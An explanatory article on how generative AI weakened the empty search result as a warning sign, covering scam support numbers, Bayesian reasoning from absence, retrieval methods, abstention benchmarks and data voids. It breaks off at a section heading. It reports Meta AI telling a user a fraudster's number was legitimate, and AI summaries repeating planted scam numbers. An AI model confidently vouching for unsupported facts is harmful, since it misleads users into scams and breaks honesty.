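# How generative AI removed the empty search result as a safety signal, and attempts to restore it

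## What an empty search result tells the searcher

A searcher who gets an empty result, with no documents returned, can learn that what they want may not exist or that they have looked in the wrong place. A similar signal is the warnings-only result, in which every relevant document describes the thing sought as false, fraudulent, dangerous or nonexistent. Both protect people from acting on things that are not there, and both depend on a system that lists documents. Since late 2022, many people have instead put their questions to systems that write an answer, and these often produce fluent text whether or not it has any basis. Researchers have since tried to restore the signal, for instance by training models to report when nothing legitimate exists.

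Customer support is an everyday example. Swiggy Instamart, an Indian grocery-delivery service, offered support by chat but not by phone. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a customer who searched for a support number and got one from AI Overviews, the written summaries that Google places above its list of results. The person who answered posed as customer support, then asked the caller to share their screen and accept a request for money through UPI, India's instant-payment system. The customer learned only after the call that Instamart had no support number.

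A list of search results can also show that something does not exist. The Quint, an Indian news site, ran a plain Google search for the customer care number of Zomato, a food-delivery company, and found Zomato's own statement that it has none. Zomato does run an automated line, but it does not connect callers to a person. A searcher who reads Zomato's statement can stop looking for a number.

Lists of search results were not safe. The Quint made its search because fake Zomato staff had taken more than 100,000 rupees from a woman in Noida, and it asked Google how easily fraudsters could use Google's advertising. A fraudster's number could also reach the top of the page without generative AI. NPR's *Searching for Facebook Customer Service Can Lead to a Scam* (2017) found that a search Americans made about 27,000 times a month led to a scam line. According to Smart Customer Service's *Fake News,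 Meet Fake Customer Support*, Google had shown that number as a "featured snippet", a box above the other results that displays an answer taken from one web page. When a researcher from the security company Pindrop called, a man told the researcher to buy an iTunes gift card and call back with the 16-digit code.

A written answer can still do harm that a list of results does not, by removing a searcher's correct doubt. In 2024, Dave Gaudreau, a Canadian who wanted help from Facebook, found a phone number through Google and thought it looked suspicious. He pasted it into Meta AI, the chatbot inside Facebook's messaging app, and asked whether it was a Facebook help line. Meta AI replied that the number "is indeed a legitimate Facebook support number" (quoted in Willison's 2024 *Man caught in scam after AI told him fake Facebook customer support*). As heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook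 users to fraudsters* points out, Meta offers its users no telephone support, and fraudsters were answering the calls.

### Forms of the signal

In the simplest case, someone types a title into a library catalogue and gets no records back. To interpret that result, the searcher needs only some idea of how complete the catalogue is.

Web search engines seldom return nothing, because most return their highest-scoring documents even when the scores are low (top-k retrieval). The signal is then a set of plainly irrelevant results, such as pages about a different company or a forum thread where people ask for the number and nobody has it. Searchers have to recognise this signal themselves, and they usually can, because the titles, addresses and extracts are on the screen.

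A searcher learns more from results that contain only warnings than from an empty page, because someone in a position to know has addressed the question. MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, has no phone line and says so on a help page, where it also warns that anyone who tries to speak to a customer by phone is trying to steal from them. A person who searches for MetaMask's number and finds this page, along with other people's warnings about impostors, learns that the line does not exist and that looking for it is risky.

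A system gives a fainter form of this signal when it declines to answer directly, as when a search engine shows only links instead of the answer box it often displays. Leaving out the box withholds the engine's endorsement, which Google should have done with the Facebook number in 2017. The warning is weak because few people notice a missing box, and those who do cannot tell whether the engine rated the sources unreliable or had no box to show.

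### Four statements that are easily confused

A person or system whose search finds nothing can report that in several ways, and each wording needs its own evidence.

Someone who says "I do not know" is saying that they lack grounds for an answer. They need not have searched for one, so the listener learns almost nothing about the company unless the speaker is someone who ought to know.

The statement "I found nothing" is true only if the speaker searched, and useful only if the listener has some idea where and how well the speaker looked. If a chatbot with no search tool writes "I found nothing", the statement is false, even if the thing it was asked to find doesn't exist.

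"Nothing exists" is a claim about the world, and supporting it requires either a record known to be complete or the word of someone who would know. Hardly anyone can say as authoritatively as a company itself that it has no telephone line. The statement also needs a date and a scope. Outlook Business' *Swiggy's New Food Safety Helpline* reports that Swiggy has launched a telephone line for food safety complaints, so "Swiggy has no phone number" may be true for general support but false for complaints about spoiled food, or true one month and false the next.

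Officials who answer records requests have long had to distinguish between finding no records, having no records, and refusing to say whether records exist. In a 2018 letter the SEC, the American securities regulator, answered a request for any complaints and investigations concerning a named man. On complaints, the agency wrote that it had searched its complaints systems and "did not locate any records". It invited further details that might prompt another search, and concluded that otherwise it had no such records. It thus moved carefully from "I found nothing" to "nothing exists", and only about its own files. On investigations, it would "neither confirm nor deny" that records existed. The agency chose a reply that would be the same whether or not there were any, so the requester could infer nothing from it.

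The Instamart customer needed to be told "nothing legitimate exists". "I found nothing" is no substitute, because there was a number to find and a person answered it. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes the same trap for searchers who wanted Geico, Spectrum or Wells Fargo and clicked on illegitimate links. The word "legitimate" adds a claim about authority, that is, about whether the company controls the page or acknowledges the number. Matching documents don't disprove "nothing legitimate exists", because fraudsters can write as many as they like. The evidence has to be traceable to the company. MetaMask's help page is unusually good evidence of this kind because readers can also learn from it what to conclude about any number they already have.

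### When absence is informative

How far an empty result supports "nothing exists" is a question of probability. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, takes up the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence and argues that in ordinary cases it is false. Let H be the hypothesis that something exists, and E a piece of evidence that a search might turn up. If E is genuine evidence for H, then E is more probable when H is true than when H is false:

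P(E | H) > P(E | not-H)

If evidence E is more probable when hypothesis H is true than when H is false, failing to find E is more probable when H is false. By Bayes' theorem, failing to find E therefore lowers the probability of H. In Stephens's example of a cabin in the snow, bears usually leave tracks, so a lack of tracks is evidence that no bear came.

The argument gives the direction of the change and leaves its size open. For the size one needs numbers, and the following are purely illustrative. Suppose a searcher thinks it equally likely that a company has a support line and that it has none. If the line exists, a search finds it 95% of the time. If it does not, the search shows nothing official 98% of the time. Then

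P(no line | nothing official) = (0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

and the empty result has moved the searcher from 50% to 95%. Now suppose the search is bad and finds existing lines only 20% of the time. An empty result turns up in 80% of the cases where a line exists, against 98% where none does, and the same calculation gives about 55%. The searcher has learned almost nothing.

In the next case, a text generator replaces the search. It supplies a number in 97% of cases where a line exists and in 90% of cases where none does. Receiving a number therefore raises the probability that a line exists from 50% to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.90), or about 52%.

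| What the searcher sees | How often, if a line exists | How often, if none exists | Resulting probability that none exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good search, nothing official | 5% | 98% | 95% |
| Poor search, nothing official | 80% | 98% | 55% |
| Generator, a number | 97% | 90% | 48% |
| Generator, no number | 3% | 10% | 77% |

The last row shows that this generator's refusal to give a number is informative, but the generator rarely refuses. For 1,000 companies without a telephone line, the good search shows nothing official for 980, while the generator declines to give a number for 100 and gives searchers a number to dial for the other 900.

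Both of the generator's rates are assumptions, and the result depends on the 90%. Published error rates do not supply it. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports how often models give wrong numbers, but that rate alone is not enough to work out how often a model supplies a number for a company that has none. If the generator supplied a number for only 20% of the companies that have no line, instead of 90%, a number would raise the probability of existence to about 83%. Whether an answer is informative therefore depends on how the system behaves when there is nothing to find, which cannot be measured by a test that asks only about things that exist.

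The starting probability matters too. Most large companies have a telephone line, and a searcher who begins 90% sure that one exists will put the chance that none exists at 69%, rather than 95%, after the good search finds nothing. A 69% chance is still enough to make a sensible person look again before dialling a number from an unknown site.

Two of the conditions Stephens attaches to his argument apply to machines. First, the searcher must have searched. Someone who never looks at the snow will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, so not seeing them is no evidence that it stayed away. A model that writes from memory hasn't looked either. Second, the searcher must take account of everything else they know. Stephens imagines a cabin guest who likes to cover up bear tracks. Once you know about this guest, clean snow is no longer evidence that no bear came. A text generator is like a guest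 who does the opposite and stamps bear tracks into the snow every night.

An empty result also prompts searchers to question their assumptions, a benefit the probabilities do not capture. Matthew Brewer, writing about geology, defends treating absent evidence as evidence of absence because it gives investigators a framework for examining their other assumptions. Similarly, a person who searches for a company's support number and gets no results wonders whether they misspelled the name, or whether the company handles support only through its app, and goes to check. They have little reason to check if they are given a number.

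### Silence in philosophy, history and databases

Philosophers have asked when a person may conclude that something is false because they haven't heard about it. The standard treatment is Sanford Goldberg's article *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* illustrates his account with the case of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague announce that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because the newspapers would have reported it and she has seen no report.

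Goldberg gives five conditions that together make such a belief reliable enough to count as knowledge. There must be a source that tends to report on matters of this kind, the source must reliably uncover and publish them, enough time must have passed for a report to appear, the source must have been silent, and the person must be in a position where a report would have reached them. The corresponding conditions for a search are that the index includes companies' support pages, that it includes nearly all of them, that it has had time to register recent changes, that it returns nothing official, and that the searcher would have noticed an official page if there had been one.

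The same article gives an example in which the inference fails. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s, hears that the police regularly stop Black drivers in a colleague's neighbourhood without cause. He dismisses the claim because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. The claim is true, but racial injustice has kept it from reaching him. Jim reasons as Victoria does, but the coverage he relies on is less complete, just as a search that finds 20% of existing lines is less complete than one that finds 95%.

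An account built for newspapers, which are made up of people who investigate and report, may not carry over to software. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) restates the conditions for sources that have no agency, such as eyesight. Such a source has to track whether something is so and make the evidence available. For a high proportion of claims, a person who relies on the source must also have evidence for the claim if, and only if, the claim is true. A poor search engine fails this last condition because its results lack evidence for true claims, while the text generator in the example fails it by supplying what looks like evidence for false ones. The generator also fails Goldberg's requirement of silence in nine cases out of ten.

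Historians call this reasoning the argument from silence, and they distrust it. A document's failure to mention an event is evidence against the event only if the author was in a position to know of it, meant to give a complete account, and would have thought it worth recording. Most historians accept that Marco Polo went to China, although his account doesn't mention tea, foot-binding or the Great Wall. The last condition explains why, for most things that do not exist, no web page records the fact, and a searcher has only the lack of any mention to go on. A company with no telephone line ordinarily has little reason to publish a page saying so, though MetaMask has one because impostors use its name.

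Database designers faced the same problem and solved it by adopting a convention. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes two ways of answering a query. Under the open-world assumption, the system accepts only what it can prove from its records, and whatever it can neither prove nor refute stays unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, failure to prove a fact counts as proof that it is false. In Reiter's example, an airline database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, so the user concludes that the flight does not connect those cities. This convention saves a great deal of space because the negative facts about a domain generally far outnumber the positive ones, and the database does not have to list every pair of cities that a flight does not connect.

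The closed-world assumption, Reiter writes, "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". An airline has that knowledge about its own flights, but nobody has it about the web. Even inside a database, the assumption can fail when the records are ambiguous. Suppose they show that a part comes from either supplier A or supplier B, but not which. The system can prove neither, so it treats both as false, which contradicts the records. Reiter shows that this cannot happen in Horn databases, a large class whose rules never assert an "either–or" of this sort. An empty result is therefore close to conclusive in a complete, unambiguous catalogue, and becomes weaker evidence as the collection grows less complete.

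### Language models, hallucination, retrieval and abstention

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train it on a very large body of text to predict each token from those before it, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To write a reply, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. A database query can match zero records, but this procedure has no equivalent result, because some next token is always the most probable. For the model to report that a company has no telephone line, that sentence has to be more probable than one with a number in it.

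Hallucination is the usual word for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Willison calls Meta AI's endorsement of the Facebook number "a total hallucination". A model may make up a phone number or repeat one that a fraudster has planted on a web page, and the term covers both errors. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), which retells a *Wired* investigation, shows that Google's summaries were still giving out fraudsters' numbers this year. Comparing an answer with its sources will expose a made-up number but not a planted one, because the planted number appears in both.

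In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component looks for passages related to the question, and the software adds any it finds to the language model's input for the model to use in its answer. In a search agent, the model itself calls the search tool, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. RAG brings search back into the process, so an empty result can again be informative. But the person who asked now sees the results only through the model's answer. If the documents are irrelevant or consist of warnings, the model has to recognise that and include it in the answer.

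Abstention is when a model withholds an answer by saying that it does not know, that it found nothing, or that the thing does not exist. Researchers often count these as one behaviour, although, as in the case of the telephone line, they need different evidence and differ in how useful they are to the person asking. Over-abstention means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly, and it destroys information just as guessing does. A model that refused every request for a telephone number would send nobody to a fraudster, but it would refuse equally often for companies with a line and companies without one. A searcher who thought there was a 50% chance that a company had a line would have no reason to change that estimate after a refusal.

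## From exact matching to ranked lists, 1960s to 2018

Empty results were already becoming rare before software could write an answer. From the 1980s, the designers of library catalogues, web search engines and online shops worked to get rid of them, because many were mistakes and people who got one often gave up. A much smaller group of researchers studied how a system could recognise that its collection held no answer.

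### Exact matching

Most computerised search services of the 1960s, and the library catalogues that followed, used Boolean retrieval, in which a document either satisfies a query or does not. Before anyone searches, the software builds an index that lists, for every word, the documents containing it. Write P(t) for the set of documents that contain the term t. A query that joins its terms with AND returns the intersection of their sets:

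R = P(t₁) ∩ P(t₂) ∩ … ∩ P(tₙ)

Consider a collection of three documents:

1. Instamart offers support by chat
2. Phone support for bank customers
3. Instamart delivers groceries and household goods within minutes

A searcher enters "Instamart AND phone AND support". "Instamart" appears in documents 1 and 3, "phone" in document 2, and "support" in documents 1 and 2. No document contains all three words, so the result is empty.

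The textbook page *Processing Boolean queries* describes how software finds the documents that two long lists share. The software keeps a pointer in each sorted list, advances whichever pointer is at the lower document number, and records a match when the numbers are equal. Starting with the rarest words reduces the work, because no intermediate result can then be longer than the shortest list. Long queries are risky because each added word can only shrink the result or leave it unchanged, and a single word missing from all the remaining documents will empty it.

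The empty set shows only that no document contains all three words. A fourth document with the text "Call the Instamart helpline" and a phone number would have answered the searcher's question, but this query would have missed it.

### When library catalogues were wrong to return nothing

Librarians could measure how often searches found nothing once their catalogues kept transaction logs, which record each query and the number of records it returned. Getz (1992), the director of Vanderbilt University's libraries, reported that 32% of more than a million searches there in 1989–90 found no item. *Analysis of Search Failures in Document Retrieval Systems* (Tonta, 1992) reviewed studies of other catalogues. A chapter version, *Failure Analysis in Document Retrieval Systems*, supplies the first four rows of the table below. The last row comes from *Using Transaction Log Analysis to Improve OPAC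 Retrieval Results*, by Blecic, Bangalore and colleagues (an OPAC is an online public access catalogue).

| Catalogue | Study | Searches that returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern University | Dickson, 1984 | 23% of author searches, 37% of title searches |
| University of Missouri | Peters, 1989 | 40% |
| North Carolina State University | Hunter, 1991 | 54% |
| University of Nevada | Zink, 1991 | 28% |
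| University of Illinois at Chicago | Blecic and colleagues, 1998 | 35% |

Many of these empty results were wrong. Peters attributed about 40% of them to items the library did not hold and about 21% to typing and spelling mistakes. These causes were guesses, because his analysts read the logs without rerunning the queries.

In Zink's figures from Nevada, the library did not hold the item in 62% of empty title searches and 58% of empty author searches, so an empty title search was fair evidence that the library lacked the book. Missing holdings explained only 11% of empty subject searches, most of which failed because the searcher's words were not among the Library of Congress Subject Headings, the fixed vocabulary in which cataloguers describe what a book is about. An empty subject search was therefore poor evidence that the library had nothing on the subject. Weighted by the number of searches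 of each kind, Zink's three percentages for missing holdings average about 37%, close to Peters's estimate.

Searchers did not always make that allowance. In a test by Blair and Maron (1985), two lawyers supplied queries for a full-text system that held about 40,000 documents for the defence of a corporate lawsuit. They believed they were retrieving 75% of the relevant documents but were retrieving only 20%, largely because the documents and the queries used different words. At Ohio State University, about 9% of requests to borrow from other libraries were for items listed in the university's own catalogue. Missing a document could also be dangerous. *Failure Analysis in Document Retrieval Systems* mentions a health professional who looked up a procedure in MEDLINE, a database of medical literature. The search found only records that showed the procedure to be safe and missed those reporting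 deaths.

One remedy kept exact matching and helped people search better. The librarians in Chicago rewrote the catalogue's opening screens, took all their examples from a single book, and told users to put an author's surname first and leave out "the" at the start of a title. Empty results then fell from 35.05% of correctly formed searches to 31.35%. Blecic and colleagues compared an autumn term with the following spring and had no control group, so the new screens may not account for all of the decrease. Still, preventing search mistakes makes the remaining empty results more trustworthy, because a larger share of them are for items the catalogue doesn't contain.

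Hunter objected to counting every empty result as a failure. A library user may be content to learn that an item is not in the catalogue, and a lawyer who searches for precedents and finds none has learned what they needed to know. A transaction log does not distinguish these searchers from those who misspelled a name.

### Ranked retrieval

Another remedy was to stop requiring every word to match. Okapi, an experimental library catalogue in London, used a "best match" search that looked for the records most like the query. It also reduced words to their stems and followed cross-references automatically. In 1991 only 3.9% of its completed searches retrieved no records.

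In a system like this, the number of empty results no longer measures failure. Walker and Jones, who worked on an earlier version of Okapi, counted a search as a failure if none of the first ten records was relevant, a test that requires someone to read the records. Jones judged some 300 subject searches this way in 1986, and 25% failed outright.

Okapi's developers went on to produce BM25 in 1994 (the letters stand for "best match"), and it is still a standard way of ranking documents. The score of a document D for a query Q is

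score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, D) / [ f(t, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl) ]

where the sum runs over the terms t in the query. Here f(t, D) is the number of times that t occurs in D, |D| is the document's length in words, and avgdl is the average length in the collection. The engineer sets the constants k₁ and b, often to about 1.2 and 0.75. The fraction approaches 1 as a word recurs, so repeating a word brings less and less benefit, and long documents need more occurrences to earn the same credit. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives more weight to rare words. A common version is

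IDF(t) = ln[ 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) ]

for a collection of N documents, n of which contain t. For the query "Instamart phone support" and the three documents above, the formula gives these contributions and totals:

| Document | "Instamart" | "phone" | "support" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instamart offers support by chat | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 2. Phone support for bank customers | 0 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
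| 3. Instamart delivers groceries … | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

The Boolean query returned nothing, but BM25 returns all three documents. It ranks the one about a bank's telephone line first because "phone" is the rarest word in the query. Top-k retrieval with k = 1 would return only that document. Any document that contains at least one of the query's words scores above zero, so the list is empty only if none of those words occurs in the collection.

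A minimum score cannot reliably bring back the empty result, because BM25 scores for different queries do not share a scale. If someone searches the same collection for "Instamart" alone, Document 1 is a good result but scores only 0.23. A cut-off of 0.5 would discard it, yet still return the bank's telephone line to the other searcher. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) describes the consequence for search tools that language models use: "a miss looks exactly like a hit".

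### Nearest neighbours

Embedding search returns results even in the rare case where BM25 returns nothing. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software embeds the query, compares its vector with every document's, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, and returns the k most similar documents. This would probably find the helpline document that the Boolean query missed, since "helpline" and "phone support" mean nearly the same thing.

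Every document has a similarity score for every query, so a search for the k most similar documents always returns k results if the collection contains at least k documents. For example, if three documents have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and a query has the vector (−1, 0), the cosines are −1, −0.8 and −0.6. All three documents point away from the query, but a search for the nearest one still returns the third. A string of random letters also has an embedding, so it gets k results too.

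An engineer can again set a minimum similarity. Choosing one requires examples of queries that the collection cannot answer, and the right value may vary with the subject, the length of the query and the embedding model.

### Spelling correction and query relaxation

Search engines also changed the query itself. The usual account of spelling correction treats what someone typed, w, as a possibly garbled version of an intended word c, and picks the c that maximises

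P(c) × P(w | c)

The first factor is how common the intended word is, for instance in past queries, and the second is how likely a person is to type w when they mean c. Suppose a common name makes up one query in 10,000, a rare name one letter away makes up one in 100 million, and people mistype the common name as the rare one once in 1,000 attempts. When someone types the rare name, the product of the two factors is 10⁻⁷ for the common name and about 10⁻⁸ for the rare one, so the searcher is ten times as likely to have meant the common name.

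Correcting the query is usually the right choice, but it fails people who typed exactly what they meant. Few people have ever searched for the name of a nonexistent product, so the engine nearly always favors a real name with similar spelling. If it silently substitutes that name, the searcher gets pages about a real product and no sign that the one they heard about does not exist. An engine that leaves the query unchanged and asks "did you mean" preserves that signal.

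Online shops had a commercial reason to avoid empty results. Singh, Parikh and Sundaresan (2012), in *Rewriting Null E-Commerce Queries to Recommend Products*, found that eBay users who met an empty result during a search made purchases at 0.63 times the rate of users who did not. Some of the gap may reflect what people wanted, since someone looking for an obscure spare part is less likely to buy anything, whatever the page shows.

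Many of eBay's empty results were correct, whereas the library catalogues had been returning nothing for books that were on the shelf. Singh and colleagues ran queries that currently returned nothing against everything listed in the previous six months, and 28% of them matched something. For the previous twelve months the paper gives both 22% and 63%, but only 63% is consistent with the six-month figure, because the twelve-month stock includes all of the six-month stock. Most of these queries were therefore worded well enough to find matching items, but the items were no longer listed.

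Shops responded with query relaxation, which drops or loosens conditions until something matches. *Efficient Query Rewrite for Structured Web Queries* (2011) defines the task formally. The system receives a query, a desired number of results k and a limit T on how many rewrites it may consider. It must produce a query that stays close to the original and aims to return at least k results. Finding the best rewrite is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so the paper uses approximations. Under this definition, an empty result always falls short of the target, even if the shop has nothing the buyer wants.

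eBay's system worked in stages. One buyer had searched for "state fair schnibbles pattern" and found nothing. The system ran the same words against the past year's listings, where they matched 14 items, eight of them in the category for quilt patterns. It then dropped words from the query and searched current stock within that category only. All the three-word versions were still empty. Among the two-word versions, "state fair" matched 3,110 items across the whole site, mostly because of a film with that title, and none among the quilt patterns, while "schnibbles pattern" matched 68 quilt patterns. The buyer would have seen 83 items in all.

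In a simulation with 120,000 empty searches, the system returned results for 39%. Seven judges reviewed the results for 200 queries and found at least one good item for 77.2% of them. If those queries were typical of the ones the system could fill, it replaced about 9% of all the empty pages with pages that had no good items.

*QueryNER* (2024) measured how dropping words from a query affected the relevance of the results, using 5,471 queries that had returned few results or none. Dropping one whole unit, such as a brand name, while keeping the product type added about as many results as dropping two words at random. Both methods reduced average relevance, but dropping a whole unit reduced it less.

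A buyer who looks at 83 quilt patterns can see that none is called "State Fair". This is harder to check when the shop reads its results aloud. Amazon's *Query rewriting for voice shopping null queries* describes a method for queries that are likely to find nothing. It generates alternative queries, ranks them with a trained model and substitutes the best one before the search runs. A customer who hears only the offers may never learn that their original words matched nothing.

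### Questions with no answer in the collection

TREC, a yearly evaluation run by the American standards agency NIST, gives research groups the same documents and questions so that they can compare their systems. For its first two years, the question-answering track used only questions whose answers were in the documents. In 2001 the organisers dropped that guarantee to make the task more realistic, and let systems return "NIL" when they found no answer (NIST, *Proceedings*, 2001).

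NIST's *Main Task* (2002) lists 49 questions with no known answer in the documents, about 10% of the 492 that counted towards the scores. While preparing the questions, the assessors had looked for answers and found none for some of them. The competing systems then found correct answers to a few of these. Even in a closed collection, an assessor's failure to find an answer did not prove that the documents contained none.

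Systems needed a rule for choosing NIL. QUANTUM, from the University of Montreal, scored its candidate answers and looked for a sharp drop between one score and the next. Comparing scores only within a single question avoided the problem that scores from different questions may not share a scale. Under the 2001 rules, however, including NIL carried little risk. Systems could list five responses in order, and a correct response in fifth place still earned a fifth of a point, so a system could put NIL last every time and earn at least that much on each of the 49 questions for which NIL was correct.

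The following year each system had to give exactly one response per question. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track* reports that 46 of the 500 questions had no known answer. The best system, from the Language Computer Corporation, answered 83% of all questions correctly. It returned NIL 64 times, 37 of them correctly, so it caught 80% of the unanswerable questions, but 42% of its NIL responses were wrong. Another leading system caught 41 of the 46 by returning NIL 170 times, so it declined to answer 129 questions whose answers were in the documents. Abstaining too often was thus already a problem for systems that copied their answers from newspaper articles.

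### Predicting a bad result list

In 2002 Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft proposed a way to estimate whether a ranked list was any good without asking a person to read it. Their paper, *Predicting Query Performance*, started from the idea that a successful search returns documents about one thing, and that their vocabulary should therefore differ from the vocabulary of the collection as a whole. The clarity score measures the difference:

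clarity(Q) = Σ P(w | Q) × log₂[ P(w | Q) / P(w | C) ]

The sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary. P(w | C) is the frequency of w in the whole collection. P(w | Q) is its frequency in the retrieved documents, with each document weighted by how well it matches the query:

P(w | Q) = Σ P(w | D) × P(D | Q)

where this second sum runs over the retrieved documents D. Imagine a language of four words, each making up 25% of the collection. If the retrieved documents also use each word 25% of the time, every logarithm is zero and so is the clarity score. If one word makes up 70% of the retrieved text and the others 10% each, the score is about 0.64 bits.

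Across several TREC collections, the rank correlation between clarity and average precision, a measure of how near the top the relevant documents come, was between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. That is strong enough to be useful but far too weak to trust in a single case. Researchers built a field called query performance prediction on the idea. Google later added a "no great matches" message to some of its weak result pages. Chandradevan and colleagues use a predictor of this kind to decide when a search tool should report a miss to a language model.

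Clarity has a weakness when what the user is looking for does not exist. Average precision is undefined for a query with no relevant documents, so the correlations between clarity and average precision come only from queries that had some. Retrieved documents can also be focused but wrong. If fraudsters fill fifty pages with the same invented support number, those pages will share a distinctive vocabulary and the clarity score will be high.

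### SQuAD 2.0

By 2018 most question-answering research used neural networks that read a paragraph and marked the answer in it. The standard test was SQuAD 1.1, a set of more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer was a stretch of text in the paragraph, so a system only had to choose the most likely stretch, not decide whether an answer existed. Top-k retrieval similarly returns the highest-ranked documents in a collection without checking whether any of them contains an answer.

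In *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang introduced SQuAD 2.0. They hired crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions whose answers were not in the paragraphs, and added them to the existing questions. Each worker could write up to five per paragraph. The question had to refer to things the paragraph mentioned, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. The workers also saw the original answerable questions so that they could imitate them.

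One paragraph on American conservation law mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, and later mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker wrote a question asking for the name of the 1937 treaty. A system that looks for a name near the right words will wrongly pick the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected a sample of the new questions and found that 21% of them swapped one name, number or date for another, 20% used an antonym, and 7% were answerable after all.

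The measure was F1, which gives partial credit for words an answer shares with the reference answer. On an unanswerable question, a system scored 100 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. The strongest system tested scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 but only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because almost half of the test questions had no answer. The unanswerable questions were hard partly because workers wrote them. When the researchers instead paired paragraphs with unanswerable questions automatically, the best scores were at least 15 points higher.

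SQuAD 2.0 gave developers a reason to train systems to abstain, and they quickly did. By the summer of 2019 the best systems had passed the human score. The skill was narrow, since the system only had to deal with a single paragraph that it could read in full. It could learn to recognise that the paragraph did not name the treaty of 1937, but it could not find out whether the treaty had a name.

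## Data voids and Google's warnings, 2018 to 2024

Anyone who notices that a web query has no good answer can write a page to match it, whereas nobody could add to the paragraphs in SQuAD 2.0 after seeing the questions. In 2004 the organisers of a contest for search consultants picked a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web, "nigritude ultramarine", and offered prizes for getting a page to the top of Google's results for it. New pages appeared daily. The blogger Anil Dash won by asking readers to link to a single post, which was still the top result fifteen years later, according to Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019).

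The contest misled nobody, because the phrase meant nothing. In 2018 Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" for a more serious version of the problem: a search term for which little or no reliable content exists. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, explained how people with something to sell or a cause to promote exploit such terms. (His co-author, danah boyd of Microsoft Research, writes the name without capitals.)

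### Why a void is worse than an empty page

Data voids lie between searches like a string of random letters, which will probably return nothing, and searches like "basketball", which return more good pages than anyone could read. Golebiewski and boyd's example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 people. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of those on the first page came from weather, property and directory sites that generate a page for every town in the country. Someone who wrote a new page about the town and promoted it modestly could have reached nearly everybody who searched for the name, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead to a second page of results.

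An empty result makes a searcher less confident that a claim is true, but a data void can make them more confident, because the people who have written about the term are often those who want others to believe the claim. Ranking gives little protection because search engines judge pages partly by the links to them and by what earlier searchers chose, and both are scarce for a rare term. Word-matching formulas like BM25 also favour rare words, so a page that repeats an invented phrase can outrank a careful article that describes the same subject in ordinary words. Deleting the bad pages helps only until somebody writes new ones.

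A company that has no telephone line, and no page saying so, leaves a void of this kind for fraudsters to fill.

Some people reach a data void by accident, and others because someone has given them the words to type. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google after reading about the killing of Trayvon Martin. The first site he reached belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and few websites outside such groups used the phrase. Roof's account shows what the results were like, but it cannot establish how much the search contributed to the murders. After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase and the results became more varied. White nationalists began promoting a different wording.

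### Five types of void

In a longer edition of their report in 2019, Golebiewski and boyd described five types.

Breaking news creates a void when many people suddenly search for a name that almost nobody has written about. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people posted the town's name on Twitter and Reddit together with "Antifa", the name of a left-wing movement. They knew that search engines would show such posts while there was little else available. *Newsweek* then reported the rumour under a headline that attributed it to "far-right media", but search pages cut off the attribution, leaving a flat statement that Antifa was responsible. Voids like this close within hours or days, as reporters publish what they find.

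Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators invent and publish material about before the public hears them. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, conspiracy theorists called survivors and bereaved parents "crisis actors", accusing them of performing. In 2018, a CNN interviewer asked a survivor of the Parkland school shooting about the theory so that he could deny it. Viewers who looked up the phrase found pages and videos that its promoters had been building up for years. Debunking videos eventually overtook this material, but they also spread the phrase.

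Outdated terms become data voids because writers stop using them before searchers do. An old name for an illness would be an example if doctors had stopped using it but patients still searched for it.

When a concept is fragmented, people who use different words for the same subject get different sets of pages. Philosopher Kenneth Boyd's *Search Engines and Data Voids* (2019) gives the example of "undocumented" and "illegal aliens". Neither searcher sees an empty page or has reason to suspect that the other's results exist.

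Problematic queries are those whose wording attracts bad results. In late 2016, Google's top answer to "Did the Holocaust happen?" linked to a neo-Nazi site that denied it (Maher, 2017, *Is Google's eagerness to answer questions promoting more falsehood online?*). Historians have written an enormous amount about the Holocaust, but few had reason to word a page as that question, and the people who did were mostly deniers.

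### What happens when people search to check false news

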